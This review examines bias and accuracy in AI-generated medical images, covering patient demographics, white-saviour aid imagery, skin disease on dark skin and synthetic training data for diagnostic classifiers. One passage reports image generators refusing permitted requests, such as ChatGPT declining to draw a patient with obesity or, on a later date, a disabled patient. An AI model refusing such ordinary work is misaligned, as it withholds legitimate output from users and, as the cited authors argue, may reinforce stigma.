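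Fourteen of the diseases occur mainly in one group of people. For example, pyloric stenosis, a narrowing of the stomach's outlet, affects babies, and eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, affects only women. Melanoma is most common in people from Europe and North America, and sickle cell anaemia in people from Africa. The other 15 conditions, such as HIV, schizophrenia and obesity, carry a stigma.

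Two members of a team of twelve medical researchers independently rated each picture, and a third joined them if they disagreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.963 for sex, 0.896 for race, 0.842 for weight and 0.792 for age. The figure for race is higher than in Mucher and colleagues' audit, perhaps because the raters had practised together on other pictures.

| | White | Male | Normal weight | Overweight |
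|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 87% | 49% | 96% | 3% |
| Midjourney | 78% | 42% | 93% | 3% |
| Bing Image Generator | 68% | 55% | 88% | 5% |
| Meta Imagine | 28% | 48% | 93% | 4% |
| Real people | 20% | 52% | 63% | 32% |

The last row uses pooled data on real patients for race and sex, and general-population data for weight. Obesity was one of the 29 conditions, so if a generator drew every patient with obesity as overweight, those pictures alone would make up about 3.4% of its total. Very few pictures for the other 28 conditions, which included type 2 diabetes and heart attacks, could then show overweight people. Wiegand and colleagues caution that body weight is hard to judge from a face, so the true shortage may be smaller.

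The pictures were also inaccurate for individual diseases. For race, the researchers added up the differences between the generated and real percentages, and called a total below 50 accurate and one above 100 wrong. Of Adobe's patients with pyloric stenosis, 79% were white, compared with 36% of real patients. The total for all groups was 86, which means 43% of the generated patients were in the wrong racial group. The standard is lenient, because pictures could count as accurate with almost a quarter of the patients in the wrong racial group. Even so, only two of the 114 pairings of a disease with a generator were accurate for age, sex and race together. Both came from Meta, for multiple sclerosis and liver cirrhosis.

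Errors in the patients' sex are the easiest to recognise. Adobe's and Meta's generators drew some patients with prostate cancer as women and some with eclampsia as men. These errors don't show in the table, where both generators come within four percentage points of the real share of men, because too many women with one disease can offset too many men with another. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that the developers overcorrected for bias. A rule that varies people's sex whenever the prompt doesn't specify it would produce these errors.

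Midjourney had the second-highest share of white people, yet it showed the defining trait of a disease's patients, such as childhood for pyloric stenosis, more often than the other models. It succeeded for nine of the 14 diseases, and Adobe for two. The models did not depict common diseases more accurately than rare ones. Wiegand and colleagues attribute many of the errors to training data that contain few pictures of actual patients. If so, even a fairly common disease may appear too rarely in the data for a model to learn who gets it.

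### Twenty per cent of whose patients?

The figure of 20% white describes patients worldwide. This is a defensible reference because the prompt named no country, but it largely determines how biased each generator appears. Compared with the American population, which was 58% non-Hispanic white in 2020, Bing would be closest, with 10 points too many white people. Adobe would have 29 points too many, and Meta, which had the best result in the worldwide comparison, would have the worst, with 30 points too few. Adobe and Midjourney drew far too many white people by either standard.

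If a clinic in Lagos used Adobe Firefly for its pictures, they would rarely show anyone who looked like its patients, but a clinic in Munich might not notice anything odd.

The pooled figure also depends on the list of diseases. Wiegand and colleagues deliberately included two diseases concentrated in Africa and two in Europe and North America. They had reliable racial data for 27 of the 29 diseases. A list with more skin cancers and fewer tropical infections would have had a higher white share. Comparisons for single diseases avoid this problem, and Meta was also the most accurate on race in those.

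### Stigma and distress

Wiegand and colleagues found no substantial excess of any non-white group among the patients drawn with the 15 stigmatised conditions. Image models that associate people of colour with misfortune should produce such an excess, and the links between Black people and hardship that Girrbach and colleagues found in web pictures give some reason to expect it.

Their comparison could miss a weaker association. Adobe drew 87% of all its patients as white, so it could draw Black people much more often with HIV or schizophrenia than with other diseases and still fall short of their share of real patients with those conditions. A better test would compare stigmatised and ordinary diseases within the same generator.

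In the pictures of stigmatised diseases from Adobe, Meta and Midjourney, white patients unexpectedly looked sad, anxious or in pain more often than other patients did. The effects were small. Judging by the published test statistics, race accounted for about 3.6% of the variation in expression in Meta's pictures and less than 1% in Adobe's and Midjourney's, after allowing for disease, sex and age. Wiegand and colleagues mention greater empathy towards white patients as one possible interpretation, but a simpler one is that the models associate strong negative emotion with white faces in general, as the models in Wei and colleagues' audit did.

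All four generators drew women as younger than men, and white patients as older than patients of other races. The researchers point out that the diseases most common in white people peak at an average age of 42, compared with 34 for the other diseases. This probably doesn't fully explain the age gap between races, because their analysis already adjusted for the disease in each picture. Differences in life expectancy between continents could still contribute.

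### The patient and the survivor

Changing "cancer patient" to "cancer survivor" in a prompt can change the person pictured from sick and middle-aged to healthy and young. Senft Everson, Gaysynsky and colleagues (2025) compared pictures generated from the two terms in *What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?* In March and April 2024, they generated 40 pictures per prompt with each of two models, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, for a total of 160. They used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, which they told not to change the prompt. The people who coded the pictures did not know which prompt or model had produced them.

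| | "Cancer survivor" | "Cancer patient" |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80.0% | 91.3% |
| Feminine | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Aged 18 to 39 | 51.3% | 18.8% |
| Positive mood | 68.8% | 31.3% |
| Healthy appearance | 80.0% | 21.3% |
| In bed | 0% | 28.8% |
| Cancer ribbon | 35.0% | 10.0% |

The American National Cancer Institute defines a person as a survivor from the moment of diagnosis, so every cancer patient is also a survivor. The pictures instead reflected the popular meaning of a survivor as someone who has beaten the disease. Half of the survivors were young adults, although Senft Everson and colleagues point out that older people have a higher risk of many cancers. The coders also noticed that every survivor looked thin and many had the flawless skin and make-up seen in advertisements.

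Eleven of the 80 survivors looked clearly non-white, compared with two of the 80 patients. This counts against the theory that models reserve white people for flattering roles, though the numbers are small. Both prompts produced far more white people than anyone would expect among the world's cancer patients.

Breast cancer seems to have shaped the models' pictures of cancer in general. Pink was prominent in 64% of the survivor pictures, including pictures of men, although the prompt named no type of cancer. *Visualizing cancer and survivorship with generative AI?*, which examined DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, also found breast cancer campaign imagery in pictures where the type of cancer was unspecified. The pictures rarely showed hospital equipment or the physical effects of treatment unless the prompt asked for them. More specific prompts could also produce more varied people.

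*Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* describes a small test in which Midjourney 5 and ChatGPT were prompted for whole scenes of care instead of faces. Everyone undergoing cancer treatment was a white woman, usually seated and wearing a headscarf. People in elderly care always sat and looked up at the professional helping them. Midjourney's patients with diabetes were all overweight white men who were middle-aged or older, whereas Wiegand and colleagues found hardly any overweight people in Midjourney's portraits. Scenes that show the body may reveal a stereotype about weight that portraits hide, but four pictures per prompt from each model are too few to confirm this.

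Image generators refused to draw some patients. ChatGPT would not draw a "patient with BMI above 30.0", a body mass index in the range for obesity. It produced one picture of a disabled patient consulting a doctor in December 2023 but refused the same request in April 2024. Wiegand and colleagues left ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Stable Diffusion out of their audit because company rules blocked pictures of patients, but Senft Everson and colleagues generated all their pictures of cancer patients with DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion in spring 2024. Whether a patient appears depends on the product, the wording and the date as well as the model. Wiegand and colleagues argue that refusing to show people with stigmatised diseases may reinforce the stigma.

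### Black doctors and white children

Photographs from aid campaigns have often shown white doctors and volunteers helping Black children in Africa. Critics call the helper in such pictures a "white saviour". In 2023 the social scientists Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse the roles with Midjourney 5.1, and published the results in *The Lancet Global Health*. According to the Ethox Centre at the University of Oxford, one of their prompts was "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism".

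Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), an NPR story, reports that in more than 350 pictures of doctors with children, the children were always Black, and by Alenichev's estimate the doctors were white in 22. The team also asked for traditional African healers helping white children. Of the 152 results, 25 showed white men in beads and brightly patterned clothes. Only one showed a Black healer with a white child, and the child wore a caricature of African dress.

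Midjourney drew Black African doctors when the prompt asked only for them, and suffering white children when the prompt asked only for those. More specific prompts, in which the doctors gave the children food, vaccines or medicine, did not help it combine the two. It also added giraffes or elephants to some pictures. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prompt "doctors help children in Africa" produced an elephant in the position of the doctor.

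The team also generated 150 pictures of HIV patients receiving care, and 148 of the patients were Black. Most people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so a large Black majority would be realistic, but 99% is too high. The result seems to conflict with Wiegand and colleagues' finding on stigmatised diseases, but they averaged over 15 conditions, which can hide a strong association with one of them, and they asked for a face instead of a scene of care.

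Alenichev told NPR that he had not designed a rigorous study. The team kept adjusting the prompts, and the experiment covered only one version of one model. But the main result does not depend on precise counting. If even 1% of such pictures had shown a white child, a run of 350 without one would happen only about 3% of the time.

The photographs that models learn from are a likely cause. A study published in *The Lancet Global Health* earlier in 2023 examined roughly 1,000 pictures from the World Bank and other organisations, many of which showed African people out of context or vulnerable-looking Black children. *Equitable imagery in global health* describes the same convention of showing people from poorer countries as passive recipients of aid. Some scenes that are common in life also rarely appear online. The writer Per Axbom, a white man who grew up in Liberia and Tanzania, recalls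 in *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice* (2024) that several Black doctors treated him as a child, but that few people photographed such visits and uploaded the pictures.

### How a model loses track of the roles

A scene of treatment has one position for the person who gives care and another for the person who receives it. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compares such roles to the arguments of a mathematical function, which different values can fill. The request can be written as

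treats(Black doctor, white child)

and the familiar scene as

treats(white doctor, Black child)

Both use the same words and differ only in which colour is paired with which role. If a model recognises every word but keeps poor track of the pairing, the prompt does little to favour the requested scene over the other. This problem can't arise when the prompt asks for one person, because there is only one role to fill.

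The model may then draw the more common scene instead of the requested one, even if it can draw each person correctly when asked. Suppose that the requested scene fits the prompt five times as well as the reversed one, but the training data contain 100 reversed scenes for every requested one. Without extra guidance, the odds are 5 to 100, so fewer than 5% of the pictures would have the right arrangement.

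Experiments with animals support this explanation. In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), DALL·E 3 got "a dog chasing a cat" right in 21 of 30 attempts but did far worse with "a cat chasing a dog". In the failures, the animals either swapped roles or did not interact. Malakouti and Kovashka trained Stable Diffusion XL further on scenes such as "mouse chasing boy" and "girl chasing cat", which show the mouse as the chaser and the cat as the one chased in separate pictures. The model then became better at drawing "mouse chasing cat". Since it could already draw both animals, this suggests that its earlier training had included too few examples of them in these roles.

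But swapped roles account for only a small part of Midjourney's failures. The doctor was white in about 6% of the pictures. In nearly all the rest, both the doctor and the child were Black, although the prompt asked for a Black doctor and a white child. The words "African", "poor" and "sick" outweighed "white" because all three are associated with the familiar picture of a suffering Black child.

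Axbom's tests of a free version of Stable Diffusion in March 2024 show how much the wording of the prompt matters. He removed "sick" and still got a Black child. When he added "European", he got a white child, but the child wore a doctor's coat, tie and stethoscope and was next to a Black adult in scrubs. Putting "sick" back made the child Black again. Adding "blonde" finally produced a Black doctor treating a white child, but when he also added "in Africa", he got a Black child with blonde hair.

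These are single pictures, so chance could explain any one of them. Still, the blonde Black child is an informative mistake, because the model produced the hair color in the prompt while the location seems to have determined the skin color. In a picture someone else made with Adobe Firefly, a prompt for a "blonde European child" also produced blonde highlights on the Black doctor, so an attribute meant for one person had spread to the other.

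The context of a prompt can override a model's association between whiteness and power. In an experiment published by Africa Is a Country, Midjourney 5.2 drew Black people in 96 of 100 pictures of a "British slave trader" and 81 of 100 of a "British slave owner". The word "slave" apparently led the model to draw Black people, and it put them in the role the prompt named.

A model can also draw a person differently when someone else is in the scene. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, asked DALL·E 3 for people in stereotypically male or female occupations, first alone and then in pairs. Their score is the percentage of people who match the stereotype minus the percentage who contradict it. For male-stereotyped occupations, the score rose from −30 for people alone to 49.7 for pairs, which means the share of men rose from 35% to about 75%. In female-stereotyped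 occupations, the share of women hardly changed, from 75% to about 73%.

Most audits of generated doctors and patients look at one person at a time, and would have missed this. Wan and Chang studied gender, but the doctor-patient scenes from GPT Image 1 suggest that something similar can happen with race.

A longer description does not guarantee that the picture will match it. In the 2024 test of care scenes, ChatGPT's accompanying text described the medical students as a South Asian man and a white woman, but the picture showed two Asian men.

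### Generated poverty in aid campaigns

Aid organisations were already using such pictures at the time of the Midjourney experiment. The World Health Organization shared one of a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". It confirmed to NPR that the picture came from Midjourney and said it had wanted to avoid exposing real children to tobacco or stigma. Other pictures in the campaign showed children of various ethnicities next to smouldering cigarettes.

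Alenichev and colleagues acknowledge that a generated picture protects the anonymity of vulnerable people. It also saves a photographer's fee, which can run to thousands of dollars, and days spent on travel and permits. But when an organisation no longer meets the people it depicts, none of them are there to object if the picture is wrong. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for "elegant African man on the runway" and got people in tattered clothes. He knew what was missing and supplied about 40 pictures of his own to get the stylish older Africans he wanted. A fundraiser in a hurry might have accepted the first result, particularly for a campaign about poverty.

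In October 2025, the Guardian reported that aid agencies and charities were increasingly using AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty, children and survivors of sexual violence. Stock image libraries offered them too. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) describes a search for "poverty" on the library Freepik that returned only AI pictures. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, said that customers drive the demand and that policing the pictures is not the platform's responsibility. *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025) calls the trend "poverty porn 2.0", after an older term for pictures that exploit suffering to raise money.

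Benest (2025) says in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* that the stock pictures are clearly labelled as AI-generated. He finds them more alarming for this, because buyers know what they are buying. Viewers can learn from a label that a child does not exist, but labelling does not address the choice to show a starving child.

The best count of campaign pictures comes from *Artificial Authenticity*, the University of East Anglia's March 2026 report. The researchers analysed 171 generated pictures from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization. Poverty was the most common theme (51 pictures, many of children), followed by the environment (35) and human rights (32). Nearly 70% of the pictures imitated photographs. Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026)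 quotes the report's conclusion that AI was recreating "harmful tropes associated with poverty, race and vulnerability".

Charities chose these pictures, so the tropes can't all come from the models. A charity that has always raised money with photographs of hungry children may ask a model for a hungry child. To separate the charity's choice from the model's default, researchers would need to see the prompts and compare the published pictures with the rejected ones. *Artificial authenticity* (2026), advice from Bond, a British network of aid organisations, blames a default to "children, poverty and crisis" and tells readers to resist it.

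It is also unclear how often charities disclose their use of AI images. In the University of East Anglia's collection, 85% of the pictures had a suitable label. Bracegirdle (2026), who asked charities' communications teams about their own practice, gives a much less reassuring account in *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone*, and found regular use, especially among smaller organisations. Both accounts may be right about the pictures they cover, because a labelled picture is easy to find and add to a database, while an unlabelled one that passes for a photograph is likely to be missed.

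## Can image models show disease on dark skin?

Skin tone affects a picture's medical content as well as who appears in it. Redness is a main sign of infection, burns and early pressure sores, but on Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest, it often looks purple, brown or grey, according to Attia and Mukherjee's *CAMEO* (2026). Doctors more often miss atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema, or underestimate its severity on dark skin because the redness is harder to see. Jaundice, a yellowing of the skin, is also less obvious on dark skin, so doctors check the whites of the eyes.

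A model trained mostly on pictures of disease on light skin could, when prompted for dark skin, darken the person but leave the rash bright red. The picture would make a lecture more diverse but teach students a sign that patients with dark skin may not have. An audit therefore has to check both the skin tone and how the disease looks on it.

### Varied skin, wrong disease

In June and July 2024, Lucie Joerg and colleagues used four generators to make 4,000 pictures of people with 20 common skin conditions. Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color* reports that 10.2% of the pictures showed dark skin. Two dermatology residents, who didn't know which generator had made each picture, judged 15% of a random sample of 200 to be accurate.

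| Generator | Dark skin | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 38.1% | 0.94% |
| Stable Diffusion | 8.7% | 22.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.0% | 22% |
| Midjourney | 3.9% | 12.2% |

The four shares of dark skin average 14% rather than 10.2%, so the generators may have contributed unequal numbers of pictures. ChatGPT's pictures probably came from DALL·E 3, since GPT-4o's own image generator wasn't released until March 2025.

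Firefly's pictures showed by far the most dark skin, but almost none showed the right disease. Its score of 0.94% would fit one correct judgement out of 106, with two residents each judging 53 pictures. With so few pictures, its true accuracy could be as high as about 10%, still less than half the figure for ChatGPT or Stable Diffusion.

A teacher needs pictures that show both dark skin and the right disease. If each generator were as accurate on dark skin as on light skin, about 20 of every 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion would show both, compared with 13 from ChatGPT, 5 from Midjourney and 4 from Firefly. The real numbers could be lower, because accuracy may be worse on dark skin. Firefly ranks first by skin tone alone but last by this measure, so varying the people in the pictures evidently doesn't make the diseases accurate.

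Firefly's 38.1% is also hard to reconcile with Wiegand and colleagues' audit, in which 87% of the patients Firefly generated looked white. Wiegand and colleagues prompted for "a patient" instead of "a person", and Adobe may have handled the two words differently or changed the product between the audits.

Joerg and colleagues found that Firefly's share of dark skin matched the American census, but the census records race, not skin tone. ConsultantLive's *Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Limited Diversity Observed in AI-Generated Dermatologic Images* defines darker skin in this test as Fitzpatrick types above IV. In the American survey that O'Malley and colleagues used, the share of people with dark skin reaches about 40% only if it includes everyone from step 4 upward on the ten-step scale, and their prompt described step 4 as "medium". The two scales don't correspond exactly, but Firefly may have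 drawn too much dark skin, and the other generators' shortage may be smaller than it appears.

Doctors don't always recognise a disease in a real photograph either. In *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence*, Kooper-Johnson, Lim and colleagues (2025) showed six dermatologists and trainees ten real photographs, ten pictures from DALL·E 2 and ten from DALL·E 3. The doctors named the right condition for 71.7% of the real photographs, 56.7% of DALL·E 3's pictures and 25% of DALL·E 2's.

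DALL·E 3's pictures were more accurate than DALL·E 2's but looked less real. The doctors recognised every DALL·E 3 picture as computer-generated, but only 41.7% of DALL·E 2's. DALL·E 3's pictures were more cartoonish but included useful details such as the scale on psoriasis. Only two of the 20 generated pictures seemed to show skin of colour, too few to test accuracy on dark skin. DALL·E 2 also did poorly with children's skin diseases, where acne was the only condition it drew mostly accurately, according to *Exploring the Potential of DALL-E 2 in Pediatric Dermatology*.

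O'Malley and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt could correct the skin tones. They asked DALL·E 3 and Midjourney to each make 100 pictures of psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches. For another 100 pictures, they set up a version of ChatGPT that drew a random number, looked up a skin colour in a table based on the American survey, and added it to the prompt for DALL·E 3. Three researchers scored each picture's skin tone from 1 (lightest) to 10.

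| Skin tone score | American survey | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney | DALL·E 3, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 45.6% | 85.4% | 99.0% | 59% |
| 3–6 | 40.1% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 33% |
| 7–10 | 14.2% | 1.0% | 0% | 8% |

The changed prompt helped considerably, but the skin in the pictures was still lighter than the population's. O'Malley and colleagues report no significant difference from the survey (P = .04), but only because they set the threshold at .01 instead of the usual .05. They also told ChatGPT that "skin color must be the priority". This could have made the rash less accurate, and they didn't score whether the psoriasis looked right.

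### The shortage of dark skin in diagnostic data

Researchers also generate pictures to train diagnostic software. This software learns from labelled photographs, many of them from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). ISIC's pictures are dermoscopic, meaning doctors took them through a magnifier that shows structures below the skin's surface.

*A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (Shabu, Ansari and Aslam, 2026) used the typology angle to estimate skin tone in 17,728 ISIC pictures. More than 70% showed light skin, and only 1,407 (7.9%) showed types V and VI. Textbooks have a similar gap. *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection* reports that dark skin appears in 4% to 18% of the pictures in several dermatology textbooks.

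The true share of dark skin in ISIC may be even lower. Shabu and colleagues counted 1,352 pictures of type VI but only 55 of type V, and the darkest type seems unlikely to be 25 times as common as the next darkest. Attia and Mukherjee tried the same measure on HAM10000, a similar set of pictures, and abandoned it. Many of the pictures it classed as dark had shadows, hair or a dark lesion instead of dark skin. Some of the 1,407 ISIC pictures counted as type V or VI may therefore be dark photographs of light-skinned people.

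Diagnostic software is usually less accurate on dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on skin types I to III than on types IV to VI. Attia and Mukherjee trained a program to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The program's accuracy fell from 84.8% on HAM10000 to 64.0% on 100 ISIC pictures of dark skin. Skin tone may not explain the whole drop, because the ISIC pictures came from more clinics. On the 63 pictures that most resembled the training data, accuracy was 81.0%.

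### Tuning a generator on a few hundred pictures

A general image model needs further training to draw convincing skin lesions, but adjusting all its weights on so few pictures could make it memorise them. Shabu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W unchanged and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table of numbers and A is a short, wide one. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Shabu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion this way on the 1,407 pictures and generated 808 new ones, which raised the share of dark skin from 7.9% to 11.9%. If some of the originals looked dark only because they were badly lit, the generator would have learned bad lighting as well.

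Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, started with only 656 photographs and made 266,136 pictures in three steps:

1. The program erased the lesion from a photograph and filled the gap with healthy skin. This produced 309 usable pictures.
2. It copied real lesions onto the healthy skin, often of a different tone, to make 80,427 pictures. One photograph of a rare disease is enough for this step.
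3. For diseases with at least ten photographs, the program learned a new "word" for the disease and used LoRA to tune an image model. The model then drew the disease on light, medium and dark skin, for another 185,400 pictures.

The second step has the colour problem described above, because a red patch copied from light skin stays red on brown skin.

### What the experiments gained for dark skin

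*Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (Sagers, Diao and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment that separated the benefit of generated pictures from that of real ones. The researchers trained a program on photographs of light skin (types I and II) and tested it on dark skin (types V and VI). They then added eight real photographs of a disease on dark skin to the training set, and finally 32 pictures that DALL·E 2 had made from those eight. The table shows how often the program recognised each disease on dark skin.

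| Disease | Light skin only | With 8 real pictures | With 32 generated pictures as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | 24.3% | 59.4% | 67.5% |
| Psoriasis | 75.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 54.5% | 61.8% | 69.1% |

On average, the eight real photographs added 17.6 percentage points and the 32 generated pictures another 5.1. The test sets had only 37 to 77 pictures per disease, so chance could explain the smaller gain. Human selection also improved the generated set, because the researchers kept only the pictures that looked realistic and medically plausible, about half of them.

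Generated pictures of one disease could also make the program worse at recognising others. Sagers and colleagues reversed the experiment by taking a program trained on dark skin and adding generated pictures of squamous cell carcinoma on light skin to its training data. Its accuracy for basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, fell from 66.4% to 30.7% on light skin.

A larger study by the same group, *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models* (2023), used 458,920 pictures from Stable Diffusion. In a test with nine diseases, a program trained on 32 real photographs per disease plus generated ones scored 29.4%, about the same as one trained on 64 real photographs (26.3%). Using more than ten generated pictures per real one did not reliably improve the score further. With 228 real photographs per disease, adding generated pictures made no significant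 difference.

The 2023 study also tested whether a program could tell malignant from benign conditions. With the best method for each group, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 84.4% on dark skin and from 73.1% to 80.0% on light skin. Neither gain remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Accuracy rose only slightly more on dark skin than on light skin, so the pictures did little to change the difference between the groups.

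Carrión and Norouzi report higher overall accuracy, but their results for dark skin are less encouraging. The table compares programs trained only on real photographs with programs trained only on generated ones.

| Training pictures | All | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 82.4% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Healthy skin and copied lesions | 81.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 82.9% |
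| All generated | 86.4% | 88.9% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

One of their fairness measures divides the lowest accuracy of any skin tone group by the highest. By the averages in the table, this ratio rises from 0.83 with real photographs to 0.95 with generated ones. Part of the rise comes from a 3.7-point fall in accuracy on dark skin, the group for which the program had been most accurate.

Training on generated pictures alone lowered accuracy on dark skin in five of the study's six combinations of training and test data, and left it unchanged in the other. Accuracy rose on medium skin in four of the six and on light skin in three. The tests overlap and some are very small (the percentages imply as few as 11 pictures of dark skin), so no single drop means much. Further training on real photographs raised overall accuracy in the main test to 90.9%. In the other five tests, it left accuracy on dark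 skin higher than training on real photographs alone in two, lower in two and the same in one.

Shabu and colleagues' results can't show whether dark-skinned patients would benefit, because the paper gives no results by skin tone. Accuracy at sorting lesions into two broad types rose from 85.5% to 92.1%, but the second figure comes from a test set that included generated pictures. A measure of how well the program ranks cases by probability fell from 0.977 to 0.948. On real pictures, the program became slightly better at outlining lesions. No dermatologist checked the generated pictures.

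### Do generated pictures inherit the gap?

Attia and Mukherjee argue that using a generator to fill this gap is circular, because it would have to learn from the missing photographs to draw melanoma on dark skin correctly. Without them, it can only extrapolate from light skin.

They also worry that a generator could smooth the irregular border of a melanoma and leave a harmless-looking mole still labelled "melanoma". The label on a real photograph can come from a biopsy, but a generated lesion has no tissue to test. Jin, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Medical Image Synthesis*, make the related point that generated pictures have no inherent grounding in real medical phenomena. Kabir (2026), for example, in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, published 10,000 generated lesions on medium and dark skin, with diagnoses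 assigned in the same proportions as in HAM10000.

The problem is only partly circular, because a generator can combine what it learned from images of lesions on light skin with what it learned from images of healthy dark skin. This may work for a lesion that looks much the same on any skin. It helps little with inflammation, because the generator would need to have learned how its colour differs on dark skin.

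Some evidence fits the objection. When Sagers and colleagues reversed their 2022 experiment, adding 32 generated pictures of light skin raised accuracy on light skin by an average of 22.4 points, compared with 5.1 points for dark skin in the original. DALL·E 2 may have drawn disease better on light skin. But the program in the reversed experiment also started with far fewer real photographs (347 instead of 1,284), so any added pictures could improve its accuracy more.

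In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on about 500,000 ISIC pictures and had it draw melanoma on all six skin types. The training captions included the patient's skin type where known. The skin in the generated pictures did not get steadily darker as the requested type rose. They point out that real photographs have the same problem, because lighting and camera settings vary. The generator had apparently reproduced a flaw in its training data.

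This flaw matters because Watanabe and colleagues generated the pictures to test diagnostic programs for bias. One program, MelaNet, detected melanoma most often on type VI in the generated pictures (70.0%) and least often on type IV (56.8%). On real photographs, it did best on type I (68.8%) and worst on type V (34.8%). An auditor with only the generated pictures would have concluded that MelaNet worked best on the darkest skin. Watanabe and colleagues consider the real and generated results similar overall. That is true for sex, since each of the three programs they tested did better on the same sex in both sets of pictures. The real set has few pictures of some skin types, so its ranking is uncertain too.

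Attia and Mukherjee's program keeps the real lesion and replaces the skin around it with an artificial texture in one of six tones, without using a generator. This should teach the diagnostic program to ignore the background. Accuracy on the 100 ISIC pictures of dark skin rose only from 64% to 66%, or two more correct pictures. The method also can't show how a lesion's own colour changes on dark skin, because it leaves the lesion unchanged.

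Generated pictures have a similar limit in other kinds of medical imaging. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies and found that adding generated pictures to real training pictures raised accuracy by a median of 4.3%. Programs trained only on generated pictures generally did worse than those trained on real ones. Only 38% of the studies had a low risk of bias, so even this modest gain may be overstated.

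Dermatologists could check generated pictures before anyone trains on them, but for some diseases they have few real pictures on dark skin for comparison. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, published analyses of dermoscopy in skin of colour are generally small and cover only part of the range of darker skin. Experts have adapted the standard descriptive terms for skin types IV to VI, but researchers have not yet tested the adapted terms against patients' actual diagnoses.

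## Do skewed pictures change what viewers believe?

Critics usually argue that skewed pictures harm people by changing what viewers believe. For that to happen, people have to see the pictures and change their beliefs about a group or a job, and the change has to last and then affect medical care or careers. Experiments show that generated pictures can shift some judgements within minutes, but the effects are modest and the results don't all agree. The case for lasting effects, and for damage to care or careers, rests mainly on research into related subjects, such as image searches, biased advice and attitudes to ageing. Some critics also argue that leaving out or demeaning a group is a harm in itself, whatever viewers come to believe.

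### How often do people see generated pictures?

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) cites an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated pictures circulate online. Most internet users have probably seen some, but the estimate doesn't show how many include people or how often a typical person sees an AI-generated picture.

Viewers also see ordinary photographs, which limits how far a skewed generator can change the overall mix. Suppose 70% of doctors in photographs and 90% of generated doctors are white, and one in ten of the doctors a person sees is generated. Then 72% of the doctors that person sees are white, only two points more than with photographs alone. The rise would be larger for a student whose lecturer uses generated pictures on every slide.

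### Experiments with generated faces

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran four preregistered experiments with Americans from the survey site Prolific. Participants looked at six faces from Stable Diffusion XL or from retrained versions that draw more varied people. They answered questions about each face, such as its apparent race or skin tone, and then estimated a percentage:

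- the white share of American chefs, dietitians or journalists, after six white faces or one face from each of six races
- the male share of accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors, after six men or three men and three women
- the share of Middle Eastern men with beards, after six bearded men or men with varied facial hair
- the share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads, after six women with head coverings or three with and three without

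For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. People who saw the varied faces gave lower estimates than this group on all four questions. Skewed faces raised the estimates for men, beards and head coverings, but seeing six white faces did not significantly raise the estimated white share of a profession. The abstract's statement that non-inclusive pictures increase racial bias is therefore supported by the results for beards and head coverings, not by the result for white faces.

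The all-white sets were more extreme than the model's usual output. Stable Diffusion XL drew 61% of chefs, 88% of dietitians and 80% of journalists as white, so a random set of six pictures would be all white about 5% of the time for chefs, 45% for dietitians and 26% for journalists. Participants may already have expected most people in these jobs to be white, which would leave little room for the pictures to change their beliefs. The experiment could also have missed a small effect, because a study with 135 people in each group will usually miss a difference much smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

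AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate is an improvement only if the original estimate was too high. One white face in six is far below white people's share of the American population, so the varied set could mislead viewers too. Participants also stated the race of each face just before they estimated the white share, which may have made them rely more on the six pictures. Telling them that an AI, rather than an artist, had made the pictures had no significant effect.

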